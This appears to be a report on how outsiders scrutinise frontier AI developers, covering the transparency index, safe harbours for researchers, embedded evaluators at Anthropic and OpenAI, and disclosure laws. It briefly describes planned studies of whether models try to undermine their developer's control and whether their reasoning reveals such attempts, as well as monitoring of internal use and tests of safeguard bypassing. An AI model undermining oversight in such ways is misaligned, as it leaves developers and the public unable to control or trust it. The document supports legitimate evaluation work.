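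Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists deception and hacking among the subjects outsiders examined for GPT-5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and testers can't learn this by questioning the model.

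Open weights don't reveal the training data. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in the summer of 2026, but outsiders still disagree about how much the model learned from Claude's answers. When critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers, the published weights were not enough to settle the matter. Researchers can sometimes extract fragments of training text from a model, but they can't reconstruct the full dataset or learn what the developer left out.

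Paid access produces better evidence of misuse than open release, because the developer can see how customers use its model. Outsiders benefit only if the developer shares that evidence.

### Do open developers disclose more?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. It has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, with some help from AI agents, and invited companies to clarify their practices.

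The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The 2024 edition covered only companies that agreed to submit reports, which probably raised its average. But some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score halved, and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds.

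Five of the 13 companies had an open-weight flagship model: IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. The averages that Wan and colleagues give for smaller groups imply that these five scored about 50 on average, and the eight closed developers about 35. However, the open group's average is raised by IBM, which scored 95, the highest score in the index's history.

| Companies included | Open-weight average | Closed average |
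|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 50 | 35 |
| Without IBM | 39 | 35 |
| Without IBM and AI21 Labs | 30 | 35 |
| Without the top scorer in each group (IBM and Writer) | 39 | 29 |

Without IBM, the open developers' lead shrinks from about 15 points to 4, and at least one of those 4 points comes from an indicator that rewards publishing the weights. Without AI21 Labs as well, the closed developers score higher. Removing only the open group's best performer is a harsh test, though, and the open developers still lead by about 10 points if both IBM and Writer, the most transparent closed developer, are removed. The groups are so small that one or two companies can change the result.

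The kind of customer a company serves may matter more than whether it publishes weights. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and all three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation before they buy. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30.

That low average fits the economics of open release, since a developer that gives away its weights still has reason to keep its training process secret. Companies of both kinds disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

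Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and suggested that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

### How commercial protection gets in the way

Contract terms that protect a model from copying can also restrict research. To study whether a distilled model keeps the safeguards of the model it learned from, a researcher has to train one model on another's answers. This may break the original developer's terms if the new model counts as a competitor. Rules against bypassing safeguards create a similar problem, because a researcher testing safeguards sends the same requests as a criminal trying to bypass them. The developer can end either kind of study by closing the researcher's account.

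Developers also hide their models' reasoning from ordinary users, partly to prevent distillation, so most outside researchers can study the models only by querying them. Some evaluators can still see the reasoning under confidential agreements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning.

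METR now works with several competing developers, so a careless conversation could reveal one company's secrets to another. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions also make it harder for colleagues at METR to check each other's work.

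### Protecting researchers who act in good faith

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow rules about reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts for this work. Midjourney had shown why the second promise matters when it banned the artist Reid Southen, who was documenting how closely its images resembled film stills.

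Companies adopted part of this proposal. Longpre and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already protected some security research. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. But Longpre and colleagues also noted that Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers can't rely much on that protection when their findings might embarrass the company making the decision.

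The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their most capable models or publishing the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing private data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused. But companies set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the promise does not protect everyone with an account.

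The 2025 transparency index includes a safe-harbour indicator for whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. The indicator measures openness about the policy more than the protection the policy gives.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like access". The arrangements they announced that autumn differ considerably.

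| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they can see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models and records chosen for an agreed assessment |
| How long | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| What they can publish | Their findings, with no company veto | Their findings, within the terms of each agreement |
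| What the company can do | Require redactions in categories set beforehand | Seek redactions and publication delays |

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives independent evaluators access because it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that information would help criminals, and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic compares the METR team to examiners who work inside banks. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

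METR had been working inside Anthropic since August on an assessment of AI-assisted research, and Anthropic later heavily redacted the evidence for it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

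METR was able to question Anthropic's own risk assessment because it had read a private version of the company's report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

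OpenAI's assessors each have a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans for a team of six to examine whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them or their successors, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, to begin in early December.

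Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks much like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but it is weak outside scrutiny if its main audience is the developer.

These agreements limit what the public will learn. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Apollo can't report what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can disclose how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

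Transluce can also challenge OpenAI's decisions by going to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so it can compare the public version with the original.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say these terms break OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors would find it hard to notice a problem that employees discuss only among themselves. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships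 with the assessors.

### Why companies agree, and who can end it

Neither company had a legal duty to admit these evaluators. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, and Altman made his promise after Anthropic made its own. Both companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents its programme as a way of meeting that pledge.

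Anthropic has another reason to admit outside evaluators. Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down together, but no company can trust a rival's promise to do so unless somebody checks. Admitting evaluators first makes it easier for Anthropic to ask other companies to do the same. Good evaluations may also reassure customers and regulators without giving anything to competitors.

These motives may not last, since a company that is falling behind, or expects an embarrassing finding, could decide that the evaluators do it more harm than good. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and also questions METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's disagreement over the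 warning threshold shows that it can contradict Anthropic, but it still agreed that the risk was low. The arrangement has not yet been tested by a finding that would force Anthropic to stop selling a model.

Outsiders have already lost access in at least one case. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. OpenAI's pilots have end dates, and the company decides whether to grant any request from Transluce for more access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

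### What the law requires

| Rule | What developers must disclose | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and serious incidents within 15 days | None required, but companies must describe any role that outside evaluators played |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
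| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar information | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union rules for general-purpose models | A public summary of training content, and technical documents for regulators | Regulators can request information and evaluate models |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No public disclosure deadline announced | Six companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

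The California law applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This matters because the public may never hear of such models. Companies can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state can therefore ask about a redaction later, but ordinary readers can't tell whether it protects a secret or hides a weakness.

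When developers keep their training compute secret, it can be hard for outsiders to tell which models the law covers. California requires a published report only for a new model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer, so the requirement may not have applied to them. Few outsiders could have worked that out before the disclosure.

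New York's law follows California's closely and also allows companies to redact trade secrets. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer can't cancel a legal duty the way it can cancel a pilot, but the audits will be useful only if auditors can see more than the published documents.

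The European rules give regulators more information than the public. A developer has to give the authorities detailed technical documents on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in them. The public receives only a summary of the training content, which names large datasets and the most heavily used websites but does not list every source. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from much of the technical documentation unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the training summary, which gives outsiders some information about the training data that the weights do not reveal.

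Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the White House deadline for hiring auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, at the end of January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

### Does confidential access resolve the conflict?

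Confidential access reduces the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny, because at least one group of outsiders can examine evidence that the company would not publish. Everyone else has to trust that group. Scientists normally check a surprising result by looking at the data or repeating the work, but the public can do neither when a company redacts the evidence.

Deeper access can widen the gap between what evaluators know and what they can publish. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relied partly on five passages missing from Anthropic's public report and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In the four-company pilot of early 2026, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. By autumn, METR could see far more inside Anthropic but could publish less than half of its most informative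 evidence. The subject matter probably explains part of the difference, since rivals would gain more from knowing how fast a company's research is moving than from knowing most facts about its safeguards.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to judge how much of the argument they are taking on trust, but not whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

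Bank examiners' reports are usually secret too, so confidentiality alone doesn't make supervision weak. But bank examiners work for public authorities that can order changes and impose penalties, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December what governments could do for evaluators who work inside companies, covering who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

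Time limits on secrecy would also help. Rivals often catch up within months, so a redacted fact may be worth little to them after a year. If companies had to release the redacted evidence then, outsiders could check whether the evaluators had judged well, though too late to influence the original decision. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it can sometimes disclose information sooner. In October it gave computing power and training information as examples of what it couldn't share publicly, and seven weeks later Kaplan published some of both.

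Anthropic is in a dispute with the British Parliament that may show whether the company will extend confidential access to elected representatives. In November, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

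Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day. He argued that a reason to withhold material from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Sharing the material with more people does increase the risk of a leak. But if Anthropic refuses again, the only outsiders able to judge that evidence will be the ones the company chose.
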